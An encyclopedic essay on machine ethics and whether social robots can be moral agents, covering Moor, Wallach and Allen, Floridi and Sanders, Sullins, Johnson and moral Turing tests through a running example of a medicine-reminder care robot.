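# Machine morality and artificial moral agents in social robotics

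## What is meant by a moral agent and by a social robot

Machine morality, also called machine ethics or artificial morality, is the study of whether and how computers and robots can make moral decisions. Its central notion is the artificial moral agent, a robot or program that is a moral agent or that people treat as one. A moral agent is an entity whose actions can be right or wrong as its own, not only as those of its maker or user. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether any machine could be a moral agent. Much of the disagreement now concerns social robots, which work with, look after or help people by interacting with them.

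### Social robots and why they raised the question

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial humans work in a factory and eventually want their freedom. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, report that many researchers now hesitate to define the word, partly because common definitions also cover smartphones. Those who do define it usually mean a machine with a body that uses sensors to take in information about its surroundings and actuators (wheels, grippers, motors) to act on them, in order to perform some task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner qualifies because it detects chairs and steers around them. A typical industrial robot also qualifies, although Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it follows a fixed script with very little sensing and no reasoning.

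A social robot is designed to interact with people in an interpersonal way, for instance by talking or reacting to touch. It need not look human. Paro, a well-known example, is shaped like a baby seal, and some people find its responses soothing. NAO and Pepper have stylised human bodies. All of them draw on anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. Researchers have tried such robots as teaching aids for children and, in one case that Nyholm et al. mention, as a weight-loss coach.

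The older field of computer ethics dealt with what people do with computers, such as copying files or collecting private data. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two co-authors coined the phrase "artificial moral agents" for future systems that would take moral considerations into account while carrying out their tasks. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) described machine ethics as a step from what people do with their computers to what the machines themselves do. Many of its examples do not involve robots, such as driverless trains and a credit card company's computer that blocked Allen's card at a petrol station, but robots were a particular concern. Industrial robots had injured and killed people even in controlled spaces among trained staff. By 2006 robot couriers were working in hospitals and robot guides in museums, and companies were developing household robots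 to assist the elderly and the homebound.

In a home or on a hospital ward, a robot meets people who haven't been trained to work with it, and its designers cannot list every situation in advance. Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of engineers may contribute parts to one machine, so perhaps no single person understands how the whole machine will respond to something new. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach concludes that engineers must either build some moral decision-making into such machines, including service robots, or stop extending them to a wider range of work. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz go further and want robots to have a set of capacities that they call moral competence.

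Social robots can face moral choices in ordinary situations. For example, a care robot may remind an elderly patient to take a medicine, and she may refuse. The robot can then accept the refusal, ask again later, or alert a nurse. Accepting respects the patient's right to decide, but a missed dose may harm her. Asking again may work, or it may turn into nagging. Alerting the nurse protects the patient's health but reduces her privacy and takes the nurse away from someone else. The best option depends on what the medicine is for, how much one missed dose matters, and why she refused, which the robot may not be able to find out. The robot cannot avoid the choice by doing nothing, because that amounts to accepting the refusal.

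### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Computer scientists call a program an agent if it responds to its surroundings and acts on them without a person steering each step. The medicine robot easily meets this definition. Philosophers often require more. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, quotes the philosopher Kenneth Himma, for whom an agent must be capable of intentional mental states that lead to action. An intentional state, in this technical sense, is one that is about something, as a belief can be about the tablet in the cup. For Himma, a moral agent must also be able to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and correctly apply moral rules in clear cases.

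A machine may fail to meet such demanding definitions because it is not an agent at all. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency, and argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within objectives programmed into them. They do not rule out genuine agency in future systems.

A moral agent is an entity that can do wrong, and a moral patient, in a sense unrelated to illness, is an entity that others can wrong. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while most adults are both. The person in the medicine example is certainly a moral patient, since the robot's makers or the care staff could wrong her by having the robot badger her or spread her medical details. Whether anyone could wrong the robot is a separate question from whether the robot could do wrong, unless an ethical theory makes moral agency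 a condition of moral standing. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) mention this assumption in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* but decline to make it.

"Moral agent" can refer to having duties, acting for moral reasons, or deserving blame. These usually go together in adult humans but need not elsewhere. A nurse who records a refused dose only because an inspector is coming has done her duty, but not for a moral reason. If a colleague acts purely out of concern for a patient but gives the wrong tablet because the pharmacy mislabelled the box, she has caused harm but does not deserve blame.

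Writers on machines emphasize different features of moral agency. Allen and colleagues treat it as defining when people are responsible for what they do, which ties it to blame. Behdadi and Munthe describe machines that can do wrong and might "possibly" be responsible for it, which makes responsibility a separate question. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, is mainly interested in acting for moral reasons. Engineers often mean only a machine with some ethics in its program. Tolmeijer and colleagues used "ethical machine" instead of "moral agent" for the systems in their survey because they found the vocabulary contested.

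### Moor's four kinds

Moor sorts machines by how far ethics enters into the way they work. He uses "ethical" to mean open to ethical assessment rather than morally good. A computer that sends spam because of a virus, for example, is in his terms an implicit unethical agent with a built-in vice.

| Kind | What puts a machine in it | Example | The medicine robot as this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it | The robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders | Its reminders affect the patient's health and peace of mind |
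| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or security into fixed responses | An aircraft's autopilot | It asks again after thirty minutes and alerts a nurse after a second refusal, whatever the medicine |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethically relevant information and works out what to do, also when principles conflict | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act | It weighs this refusal against the harm that this missed dose would do |
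| Full ethical agent | It makes and can often justify ethical judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | No existing robot; normal adult humans | It understands what the refusal means to the patient and chooses freely how to respond |

The important distinction for Moor is between implicit and explicit agents. An explicit agent acts *from* ethics, while an implicit one merely acts in accordance with it. The two versions of the medicine robot might both alert the nurse, the implicit one because its count of refusals has reached two and the explicit one because it represents the medicine as one that the patient cannot safely miss. The difference appears when the facts change. If the patient refuses because the last tablet made her dizzy, the robot with the counter treats that as one more refusal.

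Moor (2007) presented an earlier version of the scheme in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. He allowed that the difference between kinds of agent may sometimes be a matter of degree and that one machine can belong to several kinds at once. He also required only that an explicit agent have general principles or "at least act as if it had" them, which is a large concession because it leaves open whether the machine has any understanding.

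Moor advised roboticists to aim for explicit ethical agents, because full ethical agents might never exist and implicit ones are not enough for machines that work increasingly independently. In 2009 he still placed sophisticated explicit agents in science fiction. Eleven years later, Tolmeijer and colleagues counted 48 machines in the research literature that had been built, or described in enough detail to build, and were explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, a criterion they took from Moor. The two claims are compatible because Moor had in mind sensitive judgement across a variety of situations. The survey required only that ethical considerations figure explicitly in the system, and a program can meet that criterion in one narrow task.

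Tolmeijer and colleagues also object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. The objection seems right, because whatever is good or bad about an autopilot's fixed responses comes from its designers. Moor's categories work better as a description of how much ethical processing a machine does than as a test of whether it is a moral agent. They are still used that way. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, examines whether they remain useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

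### Wallach and Allen's two scales

In their book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity, instead of a ranking of kinds. The magazine Yale Scientific describes autonomy as what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity as which inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little of something comparable, because it registers the temperature and can switch on a furnace by itself, though temperature is not a moral consideration.

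Autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations can vary independently. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but hardly any moral sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on medical ethics is sensitive to moral considerations but has little autonomy, because it carries out none of its advice. A medicine robot becomes more autonomous if its makers let it decide when to call the nurse, and more sensitive if it can tell whether a patient is refusing medicine out of confusion or after careful thought.

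Machines with little autonomy and sensitivity have what Wallach calls operational morality. Their designers foresee the situations the machines will meet and program a suitable response to each, so the designers do all the moral thinking. As autonomy and sensitivity increase, designers can no longer settle every possible course of action beforehand, and the machine needs functional morality, which *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* describes as a capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges. Full moral agency is at the high end of both scales. The thirty-minute rule is an example of operational morality, and it works as long as the designers have correctly predicted what refusals are like.

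Peter Danielson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought it overemphasized autonomy. A machine can be autonomous enough to do its job well but not enough to count as an artificial moral agent, and Danielson wanted designers to consider the less autonomous solutions first. Lifts, for example, don't need a way to decide whom to run over, because the shaft keeps people out of their path. In the medicine case, the corresponding solution is a robot that refers every refusal to a nurse. This robot would score low on both scales but might still be the better machine on a well-staffed ward.

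### The standard view and the functionalist view

Neither scheme settles whether a machine that ranks high on its scales would be a moral agent in its own right. Behdadi and Munthe divide the answers into two camps. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and have phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. Deborah Johnson, the main defender of this view in the debate, holds that computers lack the mental states needed for their behaviour to count as action. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma reaches a similar requirement from his own definition. He acknowledges that the definition doesn't mention consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to suppose that each capacity in it presupposes consciousness.

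Functionalists hold that moral agency requires only the right patterns of behaviour and response, which the standard view treats as mere signs of an inner capacity. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, the best-known advocates of functionalism, therefore speak of a "mind-less morality".

Most people on both sides assume that present machines have no felt experience, so they mainly argue about whether this lack matters. It is less clear how far they disagree. Floridi and Sanders hold that a machine can be the source of a bad act, and in that sense accountable for it, without the mental states that responsibility would require. They could therefore call the medicine robot a moral agent and still not blame it for a missed dose. Johnson would not call it a moral agent, and would not blame it either. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that the opponents are sometimes answering different questions.

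## Behaviour as the test of moral agency

Functionalists have to specify which patterns of behaviour make something a moral agent. The best-known attempt, Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), describes a procedure that an observer can apply to a person, a program or a company without first deciding whether it has a mind.

### From observables to a verdict

The observer first chooses a level of abstraction, which is a set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a stated feature that it represents, such as a patient's temperature in degrees. People talking about the same car may use different levels. A collector notices how many owners it has had, a mechanic looks at the engine, and an economist considers its market value. One level is lower, or more concrete, than another if it includes all of the other's observables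 and adds more.

The next step is to check whether the system is an agent at the chosen level. Its state at any moment consists of the values of its observables, and its transition rules determine how one state leads to another. Floridi and Sanders have three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without an outside stimulus.
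- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change its transition rules, so that it appears to learn from experience.

These criteria are meant to exclude things that merely produce effects, such as earthquakes. An agent is a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine an observer watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both record patients' conditions, change their plans as new information comes in, and revise their methods after successes and failures. H kills a patient, while W cures one. One carer is human and the other is artificial. Floridi and Sanders argue that if the observer can't tell which is which, there is no reason to call only the human a moral agent.

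Finally, the observer evaluates the agent with a threshold function, which takes the values of the observables and returns a number, such as the percentage of messages that an email filter sorts wrongly. People set a maximum for this number, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if its actions never take the number above the tolerance, and morally evil otherwise. Setting the tolerance is an ethical judgement, so the procedure does not itself supply a moral standard.

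### Three verdicts on one robot

Suppose a medicine robot looks after one patient for four weeks (all numbers here are invented). The observer sees when a dose is due, whether the patient takes it, what the robot says and when it calls a nurse, but not the robot's program.

At this level the robot is interactive, because a refusal changes what it does and its requests sometimes change the patient's mind. It is autonomous, because it asks again after a pause without any visible prompt. It is also adaptable. Its average pause after a refusal grows from 30 minutes in the first week to 50 in the fourth, because this patient responds better to longer pauses. A missed dose can harm her, so the robot is a moral agent. A robot that always waited 30 minutes would fail the adaptability criterion and would not be an agent.

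The ward at first counts only missed doses that no nurse hears about, and tolerates two a week. The observer then adds another observable, the number of repeat requests, because too many amount to nagging. The new threshold function adds 0.1 to the count for each repeat request, and the tolerance stays at two.

| Week | Unreported missed doses (first function) | Repeat requests | Second function |
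|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 14 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

The first function never exceeds two, so the robot is morally good. The second function exceeds two in weeks 2 and 3, so the same behaviour makes the robot morally evil.

An engineer can use a lower level that includes the program. The program stores the length of each pause and the patient's response, and a fixed formula calculates the next pause from this record. The apparent change in the robot's rules is only a change in its stored data. At the engineer's level, the robot is therefore not adaptable, so it isn't an agent and is neither good nor evil.

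Floridi and Sanders describe the same reversal in a real machine, Menace, which Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It had a matchbox for each of about 300 board positions, and a bead drawn at random from the box determined the next move. After a loss, Michie removed a bead for each move Menace had made. After a draw he added copies of those beads, and after a win he added more. Bad moves gradually disappeared until Menace stopped losing. An observer can see it adapt only by watching a whole tournament rather than a single game, so Menace is an agent at the tournament level. Someone who can also see into the boxes finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

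The change from good to evil is the less troubling of the two reversals. People often revise a moral judgement when they learn more facts, and the number of repeat requests is relevant to how well the robot treats the patient. But learning how a person makes decisions doesn't normally lead anyone to conclude that the person was never an agent.

### Accountability and the objections to it

Floridi and Sanders hold that a good or evil agent is accountable for what it does but need not be responsible for it. Their human example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both. He was the source of these evils but not responsible for them.

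They have a practical reason for the distinction. Many people contribute to a piece of software, and engineers keep changing it after its release, so it can be hard to trace what it does to one person. If the software itself is accountable, people can deal with it directly by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Antivirus programs already treat infected files in much the same way.

Critics argue that machines lack something moral agents need, such as purpose. Floridi and Sanders reply that an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the criteria and many machines would still meet them.

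Another objection is that a machine may pursue a goal without intending anything or knowing what it is doing. They answer that observers have no guaranteed access to anyone's mental states, including other people's, and that intentions become relevant only later, when deciding whether an agent deserves blame. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can already treat people as sources of welfare or harm without considering their minds. This shows that one can evaluate effects without knowing about intentions, but it doesn't show that the effects came from an action, which Johnson denies in the case of computers.

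Floridi and Sanders respond to the objection that machines are not free by arguing that artificial agents are non-deterministic and could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But the medicine robot's pauses look undetermined only to people who cannot see the formula. Defenders of free will usually mean a freedom that an agent would still have even if observers could read its program. Floridi and Sanders deliberately avoid asking whether humans have that kind of freedom.

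Floridi and Sanders take most seriously the objection that a program cannot be a moral agent because it cannot be responsible for its actions. They agree that blaming a program would be ridiculous, but deny that moral evaluation is always about blame. Parents evaluate the conduct of children who are too young to be responsible for it. One could reply that parents do this partly to help children become responsible, so Floridi and Sanders add the example of search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, even though the search is only a game to the dog.

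They also compare correcting a machine to raising the banks of a river, which prevents floods without punishing the river. But people can identify a river as the source of harm and change its course without calling it a moral agent. A learning robot differs from a river because it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. These properties describe how complex its behaviour is, and it isn't obvious why such complexity should turn a cause of harm into a moral agent.

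### Whether the criteria let in too much

Many unexpected things pass the test. Floridi and Sanders count companies and learning email filters as agents. They also include, at one level of abstraction, a paint whose electrical properties change when vibrations could crack the structure beneath it. Its warnings could prevent a collapse, so it would seem to be a moral agent too. Even Menace could qualify if it were part of a commercial computer game, because an opponent that loses too easily might ruin the product. Floridi and Sanders accept this larger class of moral agents as a drawback of their approach, but they point out that most objects, such as a magnetic strip that holds a kitchen knife, are not agents at any level.

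Brey (2014) avoids this problem by calling artefacts with moral implications "moral factors", which lets him study what they contribute to an outcome without attributing moral agency to them. This seems to cover everything worth saying about the paint and the email filter. Anyone who wants to call a robot a moral agent then has to explain what the stronger term adds.

The choice of level is a more serious problem. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, argues that there are no natural levels, and that the level on which Floridi and Sanders base moral agency is too artificial and too simple to characterize morality. Floridi and Sanders anticipate part of this criticism. They say that some levels are better than others for a given purpose because they produce more informative or coherent descriptions. A level that hides the code is suitable for a user who has no access to it.

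This reply rules out arbitrary choices, but the nurse and the engineer both have good reasons for their levels and still reach opposite conclusions about the same robot. On this view, a manufacturer could also end a robot's moral agency for its users by publishing the program. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), side with the engineer, at least for machines whose rules cannot change. It therefore seems better to treat the result as a description of how the robot appears from a certain position than as a discovery about what it is.

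The threshold function can be used without settling this dispute. A ward can set a limit on unreported missed doses and withdraw a robot that exceeds it, whatever the staff think about the robot's agency.

### The robot carer and the guide dog

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this approach but has stricter requirements. A robot is a moral agent if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

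1. Is it significantly autonomous? No programmer, operator or user may be directly controlling it, so a remotely operated surgical robot does not qualify.
2. Is its behaviour intentional? The behaviour must be so complex that people can only make sense of it by assuming a disposition or intention to do good or harm.
3. Is it in a position of responsibility? People must have to assume that the robot has a duty to another moral agent in order to make sense of what it does.

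The robot does not need to be conscious or a person, and its beliefs and intentions may be merely apparent. Sullins gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. A human nurse is a moral agent, and he thinks a robot performing the same duties would be one too if it met the three requirements. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, he would give such a robot responsibilities and rights.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord doubts that any robot could be sufficiently independent of its programmers. According to Sullins, Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, which represented a good act, or to drop it, which represented a bad one. PERI could surprise its programmers only if they added a random element, and a random drop is not a free choice. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry also shape human choices, so Bringsjord's standard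 would exclude humans. This reply is insufficient because many people can question what their upbringing taught them, whereas PERI cannot question its program.

Whether a robot meets the requirement of apparent intention depends on who is explaining its behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched an animation of triangles and circles and interpreted it as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. People therefore readily see intentions where nobody would claim there are any. Sullins requires that observers have no other way to make sense of the behaviour, but an engineer with access to the robot's records usually does. Sullins also wants observers to use a "reasonable" level of abstraction, but this does not settle whether the nurse's or the engineer's explanation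 should count.

The requirement of a responsible role does more to exclude trivial cases. An email filter may have important effects, but explaining how it sorts messages does not require assuming that it has a duty to its user. A medicine robot that repeatedly adjusts its behaviour to protect a patient's health is a better candidate for moral agency.

Sullins supports his view by comparing robots to guide dogs. On the usual model, a person uses a tool, the tool affects a victim, and only the user deserves blame. Guide dogs do not fit this model well. Humans bred and trained them for human purposes, so one might call them a technology, but people praise the dog as well as the trainer. Sullins thinks the dog may deserve this praise, either because it performs a valuable function well or because it has desires and some autonomy of its own. He concedes that robots are far less cognitively capable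 than dogs, but thinks some have more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer.

In *Probing Networked Agency*, Balogh (2019) rejects the comparison because dogs have a nature that precedes human intervention. A trainer works with dispositions the dog already has, and these persist among dogs of the same breed even when their owners raise them differently. Engineers, by contrast, create all of a machine's dispositions. Balogh considers the objection that a learning robot also develops through experience, and replies that people still design how it learns. Here Balogh draws on Johnson and Verdicchio, who emphasize that even the most sophisticated learning machines depend on human designers and trainers. Balogh also worries that people who use robots to cause harm could escape punishment by shifting responsibility to the robots.

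The worry about punishment is reasonable, but it concerns the consequences of calling robots responsible, not whether they are. Balogh's argument about origins has the odd implication that if a scientist designed all of a person's dispositions, that person could apparently never be responsible for anything. What the dog or robot can do and understand now seems to matter more. Here the comparison with guide dogs does little to show that robots are responsible, because a guide dog's claim to praise rests partly on its having desires and well-being, and Sullins does not show that robots have either. Without these, the comparison shows only that both can be a source of good. Floridi and Sanders already say this about rescue dogs while denying that the dogs are responsible.

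### The moral Turing test

All these proposals leave an observer to interpret a machine's behaviour. *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) discussed a more controlled comparison with humans, the moral Turing test. It is based on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral Turing test restricts the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot identify it more often than by chance. People who disagree about ethical theory can still use the test, because they do not have to agree on the right answers.

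The test favours machines that are good at justifying themselves, which is different from behaving well. An interrogator might also recognize a machine because its answers are better than a human's. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore considered a comparative version, in which the interrogator reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did and decides which acted less morally. The machine passes if interrogators choose it no more often than the human. This standard may still be too low, since people may reasonably expect a machine to avoid lapses that they tolerate in each other.

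Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, tried something similar with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. A representative sample of 299 American adults compared moral evaluations written by people and by the model. They first rated the texts without knowing their source, and scored the model's higher on almost every measure of quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. They then guessed which texts came from a computer, and were right significantly more often than chance. GPT-4 did well on the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

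Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, used a more demanding comparison. They asked Americans to rate advice from a later model, GPT-4o, and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Both experiments measured what readers thought of written advice. They did not establish that the advice was right, and nobody had to act on it. Participants also judged answers to problems already described in words, whereas a medicine robot has to detect that a patient is dizzy before it can respond well to her refusal.

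It is also unclear what a good answer shows about how a model produced it. Freire and colleagues distinguish observable performance from the capacities behind it, and argue that each capacity needs its own evidence. Descartes thought that only a being with reason could use language appropriately in endlessly varied situations. Language models now use language appropriately on a huge range of subjects, so we can no longer safely infer a humanlike mind from fluent language. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to do so linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

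A model that gives good moral advice might be weighing the considerations in a new case, or it might be reproducing a familiar kind of answer that happens to suit the case. One good answer is not enough to tell which, especially since people have published so much moral advice. A better test would be to change one morally relevant fact, such as why a patient refuses her medicine, and check whether the recommendation changes appropriately. The recommendation should also stay the same when irrelevant details, such as her name, are changed. Consistent success would be evidence that the model is sensitive to reasons, but not that it is conscious.

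### Ten criteria for systems that simulate moral agency

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, accepts that language models lack moral understanding and simply assumes that they are not moral agents. He still thinks people should evaluate how well the models simulate moral agency, because their outputs have moral consequences. This applies to robots as well as chatbots. Google's Gemini Robotics, for example, guides robots with a language model that also handles inputs other than text.

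Older criteria often relied on engineers being able to trace a machine's decisions to explicit rules. A language model's processing is distributed across billions of parameters, which makes such tracing infeasible. Brophy therefore proposes ten criteria that mostly concern observable behaviour.

| Criterion | What the system must do | Suggested way to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses | Human judges and expert panels score its responses to dilemmas |
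| Context sensitivity | Respond to relevant social, cultural and situational differences | Judges score how well its responses fit the context |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist bias in its training data | Audits of the data and stress tests against the values |
| Metaethical awareness | Recognize reasonable disagreement and uncertainty | Ethically ambiguous prompts |
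| Systemic resilience | Maintain its ethical performance under attack or stress | Deliberate attacks by testers |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds for relying on it | Results on other criteria, user surveys and observed reliance |
| Corrigibility | Change reliably when people correct or retrain it | The speed and effectiveness of the change |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions | The clarity, consistency and usefulness of its stated reasoning |
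| Functional autonomy | Carry out morally significant tasks without constant supervision | Its success at complex tasks while respecting ethical limits |
| Moral imagination | Find sound responses to new dilemmas and criticize flawed norms | Qualitative assessment of its responses to novel cases |

Brophy is willing to compare a system that met all ten criteria to an actor who plays a virtuous person, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. One might object that such a system would still only be faking morality, but he argues that whether it acts acceptably matters more to the decision to deploy it than whether it understands why. He adds that humans often make moral judgements intuitively and construct reasons afterwards.

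This is a good answer if the question is only about deployment. But reliability in new situations is difficult to establish from past behaviour alone, and knowing why a system acted would help. Brophy's criterion of partial transparency does not fully provide this, because he allows "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well but may not describe what caused it. He hopes that such explanations will help developers find moral errors in the system, but an explanation that isn't connected to the cause could just as easily hide them. If a medicine robot calls a nurse because of a timer fault and then gives an excellent medical reason for the call, the explanation makes the fault harder to find.

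The criteria are also not independent, because trustworthiness is largely a combination of several others. Brophy acknowledges that good ways to measure them do not yet exist. Some criteria can conflict, since moral concordance favours agreement with widely accepted norms, while moral imagination includes the ability to reject them. Brophy's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery against the norms of his society. Suppose the staff of a ward routinely hide tablets in patients' food, and a robot declines to help. The refusal could be moral imagination or a failure of moral concordance, and an evaluator cannot tell which without deciding whether the practice is wrong.

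## Whether a moral agent needs beliefs, feelings and consciousness

A robot that declines to hide tablets in a patient's food behaves as a conscientious nurse might, but the nurse also believes that the practice is deceptive, wants to treat the patient honestly, and may feel uneasy about what the other staff are doing. Defenders of the standard view hold that a robot without such an inner life does nothing right or wrong, however well it behaves. Some of them require beliefs and intentions, others moral emotions, and others the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. These requirements need separate arguments, because a being could perhaps have beliefs without feeling anything.

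### Johnson's five conditions

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson takes five conditions from the philosophy of action, all of which behaviour must meet to count as an action that people can evaluate morally. The right-hand column applies them to a medicine robot that calls a nurse after a patient refuses a tablet.

| Condition | The medicine robot |
|---|---|
| The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states, including an "intending to act" | It has a record of the refusal and a programmed goal, which Johnson would not count as mental states |
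| The agent does something outwardly, with its body | It sends a call |
| The internal state causes the outward event | The record of the refusal triggers the call |
| The event has an outward effect | A nurse comes |
| The effect falls on a moral patient | The nurse persuades the patient to take a tablet that she needs |

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. For example, a computer's signal could turn off a life-support machine, which would harm a moral patient. She thinks computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if some of their states could arguably be called mental, she thinks they would still lack an intending to act, which comes from an agent's freedom.

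To explain what an intending adds, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, and both want to stop her. Both see a gun, but only John shoots. The difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. Johnson admits that this makes human action somewhat mysterious, but thinks morality would make no sense without it.

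If nothing about John explains why he formed the intention in this example, it seems to be a matter of chance that he shot Mary and Jack didn't, and chance is a poor basis for blame. Compatibilists, who think people can be free even if prior causes determine what they do, would say that John acted freely because he shot Mary for his own reasons. On their view, intentions have causes like other states do, and the example gives no reason why a machine couldn't have them.

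Johnson considers the reply that some learning systems are non-deterministic too. She answers that we cannot know whether their non-determinism resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. This is a fair response to anyone who claims that a neural network is free, but it counts equally against her own conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because we can't rule out the relevant freedom if we can't tell whether a machine has it. She also refuses to speak "as if" computers had mental states, because she thinks this only stretches the word "mental". But she doesn't think computers are morally neutral, since their designers' intentions shape what they do.

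Johnson's first condition includes mental states and freedom but not felt experience, so a philosopher could accept all five conditions and still think an unfeeling machine might meet them. Behdadi and Munthe, however, include consciousness in their summary of the first condition.

### Deliberation, right reasons and moral emotion

Kenneth Himma argues that a moral agent must be conscious. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, he points out that a tree grows leaves without acting, whereas dogs and people both act, but only people deliberate on reasons. He thinks that deliberating on reasons and understanding moral rules both require consciousness. Behdadi and Munthe note that he allows that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious, so his view would not permanently exclude machines from moral agency.

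If deliberating means comparing considerations and acting on the result, it isn't obvious that it requires consciousness, even though people are usually conscious when they deliberate about something difficult. Himma's claim that consciousness is necessary is more plausible for moral knowledge. A machine could classify every theft correctly and still seem to be missing something if it had no idea what it is like to lose something one cares about.

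Himma also argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. This seems to confuse whether someone deserves blame with whether blaming them would do any good. Reproaching a shameless colleague may achieve nothing, even if he deserves it for treating a patient badly. Himma could reply that the colleague is capable of shame, but he would then have to explain why an unused capacity matters so much. Semler (2025) makes a similar point about praise in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. If the purpose of praise is to make someone happy, it is wasted on an agent without feelings, but the agent may still have done something praiseworthy.

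Another argument is that a robot might do the right thing without acting for any reason of its own. Semler reports that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that no set of rules can capture morality, so nobody can program a robot to deliberate morally. They suggest that moral judgement plausibly has a felt quality, but do not claim that it requires consciousness. Two years later, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves made the stronger claim that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious.

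*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) gives an example of why rules are a problem. A programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might instruct it not to make people cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine still uses crying as a proxy for suffering, and it will go wrong in the next case nobody foresaw.

This is a good objection to writing a moral rulebook, but it has less force against machines that learn from examples, such as language models, because their programmers do not write down the moral rules. Such a machine could still learn a bad stand-in for suffering, but it would then need better learning, and nobody has shown that this requires feelings. Semler similarly replies that the difficulty lies in how people program machines, not in the machines' lack of consciousness.

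Rodogno (2016; also reported in Semler) holds that moral emotions are necessary for grasping what "morally wrong" means. To use the term correctly, one must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", which presumably includes knowing when guilt or indignation is appropriate. Rodogno compares this with colour. A blind woman with a device that identifies light frequencies could say which things are red and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw. But she would not fully grasp why one colour is calming and another is not, because that depends on what the colours look like.

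Semler thinks it is too strict to deny that the blind woman has the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people and work out that red may suggest anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. An agent without emotions could similarly learn what makes people indignant and when their indignation is justified. Rodogno also thinks that people need emotions during their moral development to acquire the concept of wrongness. Semler answers that humans may learn it this way, but a machine might learn it from examples or definitions.

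I think that is the wrong place to settle the matter only if wrongness itself depends on emotion.

On Rodogno's neo-sentimentalist view, a moral agent needs feelings, since understanding wrongness partly consists in understanding emotions such as guilt. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can understand an emotion without having felt it. Knowing when other people's guilt is appropriate does not obviously require having felt guilt.

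### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz argues that a zombie could not be a moral agent because it lacks sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She regards algorithms and robots as partial zombies because they already do some things people do, such as choosing whom to hire, without feeling anything.

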